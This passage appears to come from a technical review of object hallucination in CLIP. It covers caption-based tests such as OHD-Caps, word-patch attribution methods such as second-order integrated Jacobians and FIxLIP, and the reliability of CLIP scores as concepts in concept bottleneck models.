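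These high scores may partly reflect a shortcut. In both training and testing, people wrote the correct captions and GPT-4 wrote the altered ones. The text encoder could learn to give low scores to captions that read like GPT-4's edits, whatever the photo shows. The smaller model scored 82.0% on NoCaps, so the improvement extends to unfamiliar objects, but GPT-4 altered those captions too. Training on just 160 images raised ViT-L/14 from about 20% to 60%. CLIP may already have had most of the information it needed, or the altered captions may be easy to recognise. A test in which GPT-4 adds objects that are visible would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

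The researchers do report one result that a shortcut in the text encoder can't explain. They trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, with the fine-tuned image encoder. They then tested it on an extended version of POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the image. In one training setup, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 81.2% on Flickr30K and from 76.7% to 81.3% on NoCaps. Some of this gain came from LLaVA answering "yes" less often. Half the correct answers are "yes", and on Flickr30K its share of "yes" answers fell from 73.1% to 56.8%. When LLaVA described images freely, its two hallucination rates fell only slightly (56.4 to 55.0 and 14.9 to 14.5).

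### Whether the fault lies in the image encoder

Oh and Hwang (2025) dispute that the image encoder is the main cause of object hallucination. They doubt that a better OHD-Caps score reliably helps larger models, noting that LLaVA's accuracy on the COCO part of POPE fell from 85.4% to 81.2% in one setup. These claims appear in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, an earlier version of *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*.

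That drop is probably a misprint. The same table gives the fine-tuned version a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 85.1%. If half of 100 questions are about visible objects, those rates imply about 42.6 correct "yes" answers, 4.3 incorrect ones, and 45.7 correct "no" answers. Accuracy would then be about 88.3%, an improvement. The 81.2% figure also appears as the Flickr30K accuracy.

Oh and Hwang's stronger evidence comes from comparing the vectors that ViT-L/14 produced before and after fine-tuning on OHD-Caps. Image vectors changed considerably, but by about the same amount whether or not the original model had passed the test on that image. Text vectors for hallucinated captions changed markedly, and in a different pattern from those for correct captions. The text encoder never receives the photo, so any consistent difference between the two groups must come from the captions' wording.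 From this comparison, we can't tell whether the encoder learned to recognise GPT-4's edits or weakened its associations between common object words and their usual surroundings.

They also tried to improve CLIP's accuracy without retraining it. Their fine-grained CLIPScore (F-CLIPScore, a name Nam and colleagues use for a different measure) averages the caption's score with those of its nouns. With the original ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO and on Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. Both scores use the same image vectors, so the vectors must contain information about absent objects that is missing from the caption's score alone. The fine-tuned model was still more accurate, with 84.0% on COCO, 89.2% on Flickr30K and 85.2% on NoCaps.

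However, averaging can also penalise correct additions. Suppose every caption scores 0.30 as a whole, and "horse", "field", "sky" and "tree" score 0.27, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.19:

| Caption | Plain score | F-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| "a horse in a field" | 0.30 | 0.273 |
| "a horse in a field under a blue sky" | 0.30 | 0.258 |
| "a horse in a field near a tree" | 0.30 | 0.253 |

F-CLIPScore would lower a caption's score almost as much for mentioning the visible sky as for mentioning the absent tree. This problem can't show up on OHD-Caps, because none of its altered captions is meant to add something visible. 21 of the 27 are meant to add absent objects, so a general penalty for weakly matching nouns helps on most of them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this penalty rather than from better detection of absent objects.

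Oh and Hwang also used F-CLIPScore to filter LLaVA's training data. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% raised accuracy on POPE from 50.6% to 55.5%, but removing 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% gave accuracies between 50.1% and 51.8%. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%, and only one of the five cutoffs did much better than that, so this is little evidence that the filter reduces hallucination.

Kargi and colleagues tested the two encoders more directly by fine-tuning each one separately on captions with wrong details. Accuracy on added objects rose from 40.2% to 74.4% after training only the text encoder, 72.0% after training only the image encoder, and 73.6% after training both. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, without wrong captions, reached 62.6%. Since training either encoder works about equally well, the fault seems to lie in how the image and text vectors match rather than in either encoder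 alone. For wrong relations, such as "away from" instead of "near", training both encoders worked much better (79.2%) than training only the text encoder (50.6%) or only the image encoder (47.1%).

### One object at a time

Testing a single object in a fixed sentence avoids most of the problems with length and wording. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the sentence "There is a/an {object} in the image", once with a visible object and once with an absent one from POPE. They compared CLIP's accuracy with that of LLaVA, and unlike Liu and colleagues, they separated the three kinds of absent object:

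| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.33% | 87.30% | 86.00% |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.42% | 86.63% | 85.13% |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.33% | 88.33% | 84.33% |

Jing and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's training makes up for some of CLIP's hallucinations, because the larger LLaVA scored 91.33% in the random setting and CLIP scored 83.33%. But with adversarial objects, CLIP did slightly better than both versions of LLaVA. The tasks also differed, since CLIP matched sentences to images while LLaVA answered a yes-or-no question about each object.

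Adversarial objects were easier for CLIP than random ones, though they should be the hardest if co-occurrence were a major cause of its errors. Word frequency may explain this, since the ideal score in the previous section is lower for words that are common across all captions. Popular and adversarial objects are both likely to be common, so comparing them tests co-occurrence better. CLIP's accuracy was 1.3 points lower for adversarial objects than for popular ones, while the larger LLaVA's was 4.0 points lower. This is only slight evidence that co-occurrence affects CLIP, at least for this sentence and these objects. POPE takes its objects from COCO's standard object labels, which don't include trees or sky.

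### Newer encoders

Google's SigLIP 2 came out after the OHD-Caps study, but it has only a small lead over older models on similar tests. *CompoSET* (2026) reports SugarCrepe scores of 84.1% for SigLIP 2 B/16 and 84.3% for the larger SO400M version, compared with 78.6% for CLIP ViT-B/32. The SO400M score falls within the 95% range for the original SigLIP of that size, 82.5% to 84.6%, so the newer version isn't clearly better. These averages include changes to attributes and relations as well as objects, and they don't measure how often SigLIP 2 would pick the correct caption from 28.

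Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, got very different results by replacing one object word in a COCO caption with another chosen at random. Like the single-word replacement test of Moeller and colleagues, this keeps the caption about the same length. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption higher 95.5% of the time, SigLIP 2 B/16 69.5%, and the original SigLIP B/16 only 46.6%. Lee attributes the gap to SigLIP's training loss, which scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the others in a batch.

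But *No Hard Negatives Required* reports that SigLIP B/16 scores 95.3% on SugarCrepe's replaced objects, and SigLIP models also beat CLIP on OHD-Caps. Lee's results for SigLIP 2 are erratic: it preferred the original caption 68% of the time when the change in meaning was moderate but only 12% when it was strong. A fault in how Lee's test prepared text for the SigLIP models seems more likely than an inability to detect replaced objects.

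## Scoring pairs of words and image regions

A relevance value for a caption word doesn't show which part of the photo earned it. If "sky" has a value of 0.03, that could come from the blue patches at the top, from the grass, or from the horse. A heatmap of how much each patch contributed to the whole caption's score doesn't settle this either. Suppose the score of the horse photo divides among words and regions like this, with invented numbers and only three of the caption's words:

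| | Sky patches | Horse patches | Field patches | Word's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| sky | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| tree | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Region's total | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Suppose that "sky" got its 0.04 from the field patches and nothing from the sky patches, while "tree" got 0.04 from the sky patches and −0.01 from the field patches. Every total in the table would stay the same, but CLIP would be matching "sky" with grass. First-order methods give at most the totals, so they can't distinguish these two cases. Second-order attribution estimates the individual values inside the table.

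### From two blanks to a table of pairs

The pair values of Moeller and colleagues add up to a difference $D$ between the CLIP score and scores with blank inputs, a black image $r_a$ and a text of padding tokens $r_b$. Because CLIP multiplies an image vector $g(a)$ by a text vector $h(b)$, the four terms factor into a product:

$$D = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \big[g(a) - g(r_a)\big] \cdot \big[h(b) - h(r_b)\big]$$

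$D$ is therefore the change in the image vector when the photo replaces the black image, multiplied by the change in the text vector when the caption replaces the padding.

The next step divides each change among the parts of the input that caused it. It builds on integrated gradients, an established method for models with one input. A gradient at the real input gives only the slope at that point, which can give the wrong total change. For example, if an output equals $x^2$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 3, the output rises by 9, but the slope at 3 is 6, which would give 6 × 3 = 18. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between 0 and 3, which is 3 and gives the correct total of 9.

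An encoder has many inputs and many outputs, so its slopes form a table, called a Jacobian. Moeller and colleagues average the Jacobian along a straight line from the blank to the real input, using 50 points. For output $k$ and input $i$ of the image encoder, this integrated Jacobian is

$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

They compute $J^b$ for the text encoder in the same way and combine the two:

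$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\right) (b - r_b)_j$$

A positive $A_{ij}$ means that input $i$ of the photo and input $j$ of the caption push the two vectors in matching directions. Each patch and each token consists of many such inputs, so the method sums the values for each patch-token pair to produce a table with one value per pair. The values in the table add up to $D$, apart from a small error from using 50 points instead of a continuous line.

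A reader can find how much of the relevance of "sky" comes from a region by adding up the word's row over that region's patches. Adding together the columns for the horse's patches shows which words they support.

Moeller and colleagues apply these formulas to the vectors from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, rather than to pixels and raw words, because working back to the raw inputs takes far more computation. By that layer, attention has mixed information between positions many times. A sky patch beside the horse's ears may hold information about the horse, and the vector at the position of "sky" holds information about the earlier words. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that such vectors are no longer strictly tied to one place in the input.

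### When a blank does not score zero

Moeller and colleagues assume that the three scores with a blank in them are close to zero, so that the table adds up to the CLIP score, but they give no measured values. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) applies the method to CLIP and relies on earlier work in which ignoring the blank scores made little difference. That work was on models that compare two texts, and CLIP may well behave differently because even unrelated images and texts usually score above zero.

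Suppose the horse photo and its caption score 0.30, the caption scores 0.18 with a black image, the photo scores 0.19 with padding, and the black image and padding score 0.17 together. Then $D$ is 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.19 + 0.17 = 0.10, so the table accounts for a third of the CLIP score. A value of 0.02 for "tree" would be 20% of the table's total but less than 7% of the CLIP score.

The missing part can also differ between words. If adding "tree" raised the caption's score by 0.01 with every image, including a black one, the table would omit this increase, but deleting the word would reveal it. Omitting it helps when judging grounding, because an increase that occurs with every image can't come from a visible tree. The subtraction also removes whatever the caption's vector has in common with the padding text's, which may include much of the shared text component. Pair values are therefore better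 for comparing regions for a word than for stating what percentage of the CLIP score comes from that word.

### How much relevance falls inside the object's box

For their box test, Moeller and colleagues used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from Hard Negative Captions (HNC). A program writes HNC's simple captions from lists of the objects in a photo and their relations. The test included only objects that were the sole example of their class in the photo and had a box larger than one patch.

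Their two measures come from the pointing game, a common test for heatmaps. Pointing-game accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the patch with the highest value for the word lies inside the object's box. Pointing-game energy is the share of the word's positive relevance that falls inside the box. On COCO, two versions of CLIP with the same ViT-B/16 design gave these results:

| Training data | Fine-tuned on COCO | Median energy | Accuracy |
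|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | No | 72.3% | 79.0% |
| OpenAI's | Yes | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| LAION | No | 49.4% | 63.3% |
| LAION | Yes | 71.1% | 83.2% |

With OpenAI's model, a word typically got nearly three-quarters of its positive relevance from inside the correct box, although the model's training included no boxes. With the LAION model, the share was about half. Both models did worse on Flickr30k (64.4% for OpenAI's and 38.2% for LAION's) and on HNC (57.0% and 40.0%).

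The fine-tuning used COCO's captions and the ordinary contrastive loss, without boxes. It raised the COCO medians of four other publicly available models from between 38.5% and 46.5% to between 57.5% and 72.4%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that, even after training on billions of web images, CLIP models need explicit exposure to some kinds of object before they can match them well to words. A heatmap from one version of CLIP is therefore weak evidence about another version.

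Averaging the slopes along a line also matters. Interaction-CAM, an earlier method, is equivalent to the same calculation using only the slope at the real input, with zeros as the blanks. With OpenAI's model, its median energy on COCO was only 38.6%.

Average energy also varied greatly between classes, from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards in the LAION model before fine-tuning. Bears and elephants were near the top, while mobile phones and baseball bats were near the bottom. Object size probably explains some of this range, because a sheep or an elephant often fills much of a photo and a snowboard rarely does. If a word's positive relevance were spread evenly over the image, an object whose box covered 7% of the image would have an energy of 0.07. Horses were among the classes that improved most with fine-tuning.

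### Words paired with the wrong object

A heatmap can be bright on the right object and on several wrong ones. To measure this, Moeller and colleagues chose COCO photos with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once, and scored each word against its own object and the other one. The score was positive for the word's own object in 97.1% of cases and negative for the other object in 65.6%, or 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO.

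A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score for the caption. But about a third of the values for the wrong object were not negative, so a positive value is only about 2.8 times as common for the right object as for the wrong one (97.1 divided by 34.4). A positive value is thus modest evidence that CLIP has matched a word with its own object. The energy measure is useful because the size of the value is more informative than its sign.

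They also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible alternative, without changing the photo. On a small, hand-edited set of COCO pairs, the CLIP score fell in 95.2% of cases, and the value for the pair formed by the object word and the original object's box also fell in 95.2%. On HNC, the score fell in 89.1% of cases but the pair value fell in only 74.1%. So in some HNC captions the score fell even though the new word got at least as much relevance from the original object's box as the old word had. The drop in those cases must have come from elsewhere in the photo, from other words, or from parts of the score that the table leaves out.

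CLIP may detect these replacements, like FOIL's swapped nouns, more easily than an added "tree", whose relevance could come from any part of the field.

Moeller and colleagues examined COCO cases with an energy below 0.2, about 200 for each of three models, and found that about half of these failures involved visually correlated scenes. The rest involved relevance that spilled slightly over the edge of the box, partly hidden objects, misidentified objects, or unusual scenes. Positive values for the wrong object were also frequent in correlated scenes.

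This suggests contextual co-occurrence, but the group doesn't report what proportion of the successful cases were correlated scenes. COCO contains many kitchens, streets and sports grounds. If half of all its photos were correlated scenes, finding them in half of the failures would be little evidence that co-occurrence caused those failures. The positive values for wrong objects are better evidence because they show which part of the scene the word's relevance came from.

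### FIxLIP's masking game

Baniecki and colleagues score word-patch pairs by hiding parts of the inputs instead of computing gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, treats each word and image patch as a player in a cooperative game. A mask determines which players are visible, and the value of that set of players is the CLIP score of the masked photo and caption.

A game with two players, the word "sky" and the block of sky patches, shows how this works. Suppose the rest of the photo and caption stays hidden and CLIP gives these scores:

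| | Sky patches hidden | Sky patches visible |
|---|---|---|
| "Sky" hidden | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| "Sky" visible | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The constant is 0.18. Alone, the word adds 0.01 and the patches add 0.02, so the score would be 0.21 if they had no effect on each other. The score with both visible is 0.26, so the pair's value is 0.05. Moeller and colleagues use the same four-term difference (0.26 − 0.19 − 0.20 + 0.18), but FIxLIP also gives the other three values.

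For ViT-B/32, the horse photo and caption have 49 patches and 12 words, so there are 61 players and 1,830 pairs, including pairs of two words or two patches. FIxLIP predicts the score of any mask $M$ with

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

and chooses the values that make the squared errors as small as possible over many random masks. The formula can't fit them all, because three or more players can affect one another in ways that pairs don't capture.

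How well it fits a particular kind of mask depends on $p$, the probability that each player stays visible. At $p$ = 0.5, every possible mask counts equally, and most masks hide about half of the photo and half of the caption. CLIP was trained on few inputs like these, so its scores for them may have little to do with how it handles the full photo. Raising $p$ to 0.7 keeps more visible and makes the inputs more normal, while lowering it to 0.3 hides most of the photo and caption.

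The best-fitting pair values are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after a measure of voting power. In the horse example, the value for "sky" and one sky patch is the average of the four-term difference over random masks of the other 59 players, each visible with probability $p$. The better-known Shapley interactions weight the masks differently. Baniecki and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf version because it lets them choose $p$ and draw the image and text masks separately. Reusing the encoder outputs made the scoring more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster.

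Even so, their experiments used about two million masked scores per explanation. Larger grids also need shortcuts, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. The group either scores only the 5,880 pairs of a text token and a patch or first picks the 72 most important players.

FIxLIP computes a single word's relevance by adding the word's own value to $p$ times the sum of its pair values, so the result depends on $p$. In the small game, "sky" would get 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.035 at $p$ = 0.5 and 0.045 at $p$ = 0.7. The pair value is 0.05 in both cases, so part of the word's apparent relevance comes from the choice of masks.

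In one of the group's examples, the caption mentions an elephant and a white bird. "Bird" has a strong positive value when paired with the one patch that shows the bird, but the word's individual value is negative, and removing it might raise the CLIP score. So an incidental word can match its object well without helping the caption. In another example, the strongest pair joined "doll" in the caption to a patch showing the printed word "dollar". A relevance score for "doll" alone would have looked like evidence that the photo showed a doll.

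### Where the two methods disagree

Baniecki and colleagues tested both methods with a different pointing game. They put four ImageNet photos into one image, such as a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor, and paired it with a text naming one to four of them. A pair value counts as correct if it is positive for a word and its own photo or negative for a word and another photo. The result is the correct share of the total, ignoring signs. These are the averages over 500 inputs for ViT-B/32:

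| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE (first-order) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p$ = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

First-order methods could hardly score well when the text named all four objects. If every word has the same all-positive heatmap, the score is 0.25 however good the heatmap is, because each photo is right for only one word in four. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the random baseline, but pair values with random signs would score about 0.5. Both second-order methods score much higher than that. The method of Moeller and colleagues does best when the text names two or more objects, on ViT-B/16 as well.

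Each photo fills a quarter of the image, so no object has an advantage from its size. But the test counts the whole quarter as correct, so "goldfish" still scores well if its relevance comes from the water around the fish. The test also puts unrelated things side by side, so it leaves out the correlated scenes where CLIP makes many of its mistakes.

The ranking reversed when Baniecki and colleagues deleted or inserted words and patches together in 1,000 COCO image-caption pairs. FIxLIP found the combinations that mattered most, as well as some whose removal raised the CLIP score. The method of Moeller and colleagues failed to rank combinations correctly. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it assigns no values to single words or patches, or to pairs of words or pairs of patches. Setting $p$ to 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and 0.3 worked better when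 more was missing.

FIxLIP has an advantage in this test because it fits its values to masked inputs of the same type. Moeller and colleagues' method did well in their own deletion tests, which removed only patches or only words. With OpenAI's model, removing the highest-valued patches first gave an area under the score curve of 16.3, compared with 20.5 for a random order (lower is better). For words, the figures were 1.06 and 1.31.

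The method of Moeller and colleagues is therefore the better choice for finding where a word's relevance comes from, and FIxLIP is better for predicting how removing parts of the input changes the score. Neither comparison tests hallucinated words directly. For the deletion test, Baniecki and colleagues chose the COCO pairs with the highest CLIP scores, and captions that match their photos so well rarely name objects that aren't there.

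### Comparing word vectors with patch vectors

Comparing each word's vector directly with each patch's vector takes much less compute. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, call their version TCLIP. It projects all the final patch and word vectors, not only the class token and the end marker, into the space where CLIP compares images with texts. It then computes a cosine for every word-patch pair, without needing gradients.

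The raw cosines are noisy, so TCLIP repeats the calculation for 25 slightly shifted copies of the photo, lines up the maps, drops extreme values and averages the rest. It then splits the patches into high and low groups and sets the low ones to the map's minimum. Finally, it smooths the result to produce the heatmap.

On ImageNet-S, a set of photos with outlined objects, the brightest point of TCLIP's heatmap fell on the named object in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for CLIP Surgery and 47.0% for GAE. The object received 0.445 of the heatmap's total, hardly more than GAE's 0.443, so TCLIP's advantage is mostly in the position of the peak. On COCO, Khan and Lee drew a box around the largest bright area and counted it as correct if it shared with the true box more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. TCLIP's box was correct in 19.1% of cases, compared with 12.8% for GAE.

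TCLIP's values, like those in Li and colleagues' patch-text maps, are not shares of a CLIP score. Training also doesn't directly make a word's vector resemble the vectors of the patches that show its object. Moeller and colleagues tested a plain version of this approach with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by multiplying the final word and patch vectors. The brightest patch fell inside the object's box in 21.4% of COCO cases, compared with 79.0% for their own method. TCLIP's shifting and thresholding may account for much of its better result, but Khan and Lee don't test them separately, and the two studies use different models and photos.

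Khan and Lee also show heatmaps for "mountain" and "lake" that cover the right parts of several landscapes, but these are selected examples without scores. Even a sharp heatmap is weak evidence of grounding. In their example "a woman with her dog and cat", the word "with" produces a focused bright area between the woman and her pets, although it doesn't name anything visible. A heatmap for "tree" could be just as focused in a treeless field, particularly since the vector for "tree" also contains information from "horse" and "field".

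### Verbs that earn relevance from objects

Shankar and colleagues found a clear case of a word getting relevance from something it doesn't name. They used 18 pictures from a 1999 experiment on how people understand speech. One shows a boy with a cake, a toy train and other objects. People who heard "the boy will eat" tended to look at the cake before anyone mentioned it. After "the boy will move", they looked at various movable things.

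Shankar and colleagues used the method of Moeller and colleagues to test whether CLIP's relevance shifts in the same way. At each point in the sentence, they added up the relevance of all the words so far, set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to add up to 1. They then subtracted the average for the other objects from the value for the cake. At the verb and the following "the", this difference was 0.267 higher for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" across four CLIP models. The gap between the two kinds of verb ranged from 0.227 to 0.318 in the individual models. Once the sentence named the cake, the gap was only 0.033, which could easily be chance.

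"Eat" therefore gets relevance from cake patches. A similar calculation with the text encoder alone showed only a weak trend that could have been due to chance. Shankar and colleagues can't tell whether CLIP uses the whole sentence to anticipate its object or has only learned that "eat" and cakes go together. The learned association is enough to explain word relevance. In a caption for the horse photo, "grazing" might get relevance from the grass in the same way, although the study tested only 18 pictures and no scenery.

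The claim that the relevance comes before the cake is mentioned needs some caution, because the group ran each complete sentence through CLIP and only then divided the relevance among its words. The position of "eat" contains nothing from later words, but the end marker is computed from the whole sentence, so "cake" could have changed the effect of "eat" on it. Both versions of each sentence ended with the same object, so the presence of "cake" alone can't explain the difference between the verbs. Running CLIP on just "the boy will eat" would remove the problem. The group also left out a fifth model, whose relevance for the target object was already negative at the verb, and attributed the negative relevance to a fault in the model or in their procedure.

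### Why a large region such as the sky scores well

COCO's 80 boxed object classes include neither "tree" nor "sky", and the closest is "potted plant". The COCO box results for Moeller and colleagues' method and for TCLIP therefore don't cover either word, and neither do the ten labels in FIxLIP's pointing game. Flickr30k has boxes for some scenery phrases, but Moeller and colleagues report one figure for all phrases together. PASCAL Context labels sky, trees and grass pixel by pixel, but Li and colleagues' results for CLIP Surgery on it are averages over many labels.

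COCO-Stuff would be a good place to start, because it labels sky, trees and other scenery in COCO photos. With those labels, one could calculate the pointing-game energy for "sky" on the same kind of photos that Moeller and colleagues used. The results would look too good without a correction for the size of the sky region.

If a word's positive relevance were spread evenly over the horse photo, the 14 sky patches would get 14/49 of it, or 29%. With a sloping horizon, the sky might reach down to the fifth row on one side. A box around it would then cover 35 patches, including parts of the field and probably the horse's head. Evenly spread relevance would give this box an energy of 71%, close to the 72.3% median for OpenAI's model on COCO objects. A patch picked at random would also land in the box 71% of the time. The exact outline of the sky would leave out the horse and the field, but it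 may still cover a large part of the image.

One way to correct for this is to compare the energy $E$ with the region's share of the image $q$:

$$\frac{E - q}{1 - q}$$

The corrected value is 0 when the relevance is spread evenly and 1 when it all falls inside the region. If "sky" has an energy of 80% in a box that covers 71% of the photo, its corrected value is 0.31. If "snowboard" has an energy of 40% in a box that covers 4%, its corrected value is 0.38, so "snowboard" is better located even though its raw energy is half as high.

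The correction assumes that relevance would otherwise spread evenly, which may be wrong if a few patches receive high relevance whatever the word. High-norm patches, for example, often occur in clear sky. Scoring a second word can check for this. If "boat" also has 80% of its positive relevance inside the sky box of a photo without a boat, the high figure for "sky" comes from the region, not the word.

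## What goes wrong when CLIP scores are read as concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for every concept on a fixed list, such as "tail", "wheel" or "pointed arch", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can check the scores to see why the model predicted a class, and correct any that look wrong. The first such models needed training photos that people had labelled for every concept. CLIP removes the need for these labels, because its score for a photo and the word "tail" can replace a tail detector. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 concept-based methods, 28 of which use CLIP.

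Such a model can classify well even if a high score for "tail" is a poor sign of a tail. For an image vector $v$ and concept vectors $t_k$, the score of class $c$ is usually

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k W_{ck}\,(v\cdot t_k) = b_c + \Big(\sum_k W_{ck}\,t_k\Big)\cdot v$$

where the weights $W_{ck}$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. Explanations use the first form. If "tail" has a weight of 20 for the class "tiger cat" and a CLIP score of 0.19, it contributes 3.8. But the second form is an ordinary linear classifier applied to the image vector. ViT-B/32 vectors have 512 numbers, so with a list of several thousand concepts, suitable weights can usually reproduce any linear classifier. The list then places no limit on what the classifier can use, and good accuracy is no evidence that the "tail" score depends on tails. Allowing only a few concepts per class does impose a limit, but the few scores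 that remain can still be wrong about the photo.

### Scores for parts that are out of view

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's score for a part depends on the part being visible. They chose a part and two classes, one that normally has the part and one that doesn't. In one case the part was "tail" and the classes were tiger cats and gondolas. They compared the scores for "tail" on photos of cats with the tail in view, photos of cats with no tail in view, and photos of gondolas. There were ten such combinations from ImageNet, ten from CUB (a collection of bird photos) and nine from MonumAI (photos of monuments labelled by architectural style). These are the average scores, apparently cosines multiplied by 100:

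| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the photos without the part scored higher than the photos with it. A coin toss would give 50%.

On ImageNet, a visible part raised the CLIP score by only 0.17, while belonging to the right class raised it by 4.36, about 26 times as much, even with the part out of view. On MonumAI the two differences were 0.07 and 1.38. On CUB, photos without the part scored slightly higher than photos with it.

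Some of the ImageNet gap comes from comparing very different classes, since nobody would expect a gondola to score well for "tail" or a strawberry for "wing". But class membership also affected the score far more than the visible part did in CUB, which compares birds with birds, and in MonumAI, which compares, for example, Gothic buildings with baroque ones.

Comparisons of single photos gave a similar result. Kazmierczak and colleagues computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen photo with the part outscores a photo of the same class without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. CLIP's score, leaving out a few small terms, had an AUC of 0.495 on ImageNet, 0.485 on CUB and 0.550 on MonumAI.

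The true effect of a visible part may be somewhat larger, because photos without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to score higher. A close-up of a cat's face, for example, shows no tail but is clearly a cat. On CUB, an object detector labeled which parts were visible, so a belly or tail that it missed would have counted as absent. The failure rates are also rough, because each dataset has only about ten combinations and one unusual combination can shift the rate by ten percentage points.

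These are parts of objects, and scenery may behave differently. Nearly every cat has a tail, so a high "tail" score correctly describes the animal even when the tail isn't visible in the photo. Fields without trees are common, so CLIP's training should separate "tree" from "field" more than "tail" from "cat", and a visible tree may affect the score more than a visible tail does. The study didn't include scenery words, so its ratios can't be applied to "tree".

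### Dividing the image vector by layer, head and patch

If the "tail" score is high without a tail, something else in the photo must be raising it. A way to look for the cause comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Each layer of the image encoder adds its output to a running vector for the class token, so the final vector is the sum of what all the layers added. What an attention layer adds is itself a sum over its heads and over the tokens that each head draws on. Leaving out a normalisation step, the contribution of patch $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is

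$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the patch's vector when it enters the layer, $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the class token to the patch, $W$ is a matrix specific to the head, and $P$ is CLIP's final projection. The dot product of $c_{i,l,h}$ and the text vector for "tree" is that patch and head's contribution to the "tree" score. Adding these contributions across patches gives a total for each head, and adding them across heads gives a total for each patch. The patch totals can be displayed as a heatmap.

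Most of what matters for classification comes from the last four attention layers. Besides attention, each layer has a block that processes every token separately. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all these blocks with their averages over many images, ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all attention layers except the last four also caused little loss. This leaves 64 attention heads to examine in ViT-L/14.

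The TextSpan algorithm finds what each head responds to by searching 3,498 short image descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, then removes that direction and repeats the search. Some heads were quite specialised. One head's top descriptions were about colours, another's were about shapes, and another's were about the number of things in the picture. One head's top descriptions included "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", so it seems to respond to the type of place. If such a head contributes to "tree" in the treeless horse photo, the likely cause is the setting. But many heads had no clear theme.

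The head labels predicted some of CLIP's behaviour. On Waterbirds, a benchmark that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, Gandelsman and colleagues removed the heads they labelled as responding to location. ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads instead raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. For the larger ViT-H/14, removing location heads helped much less, raising accuracy from 37.2% to 43.3%.

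The patch heatmaps also worked fairly well. The group first subtracted the average map for all ImageNet class names, which removes much of the effect of the shared text component. On 4,276 photos with outlined objects, the maps overlapped the correct regions by 54.5% on average, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

The method counts only direct contributions. If a head in an early layer detects foliage and a later head passes this information on to the class token, the method attributes the whole contribution to the later head. Patches have the same problem, because attention mixes information between them before the last four layers. A positive value for "tree" at a grass patch could therefore come from something elsewhere in the photo.

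### CHILI's object and context parts

CHILI, the method that Kazmierczak and colleagues propose, uses this decomposition to divide a concept's score into one part for the object and another for its surroundings. It first smooths each head's heatmap with a filter that removes isolated high-norm patches. It then compares the map with outlines of the concept drawn on a set of training photos. The head gets a weight

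$$w_{l,h} = \text{average of } \big(1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\big)$$

where IoU is the overlap between the outline and the region where the map is above its own average, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A head that usually highlights the named thing gets a higher weight than one that doesn't. CHILI multiplies every value in the head's map by $w$ to get the object part and by $1-w$ to get the context part.

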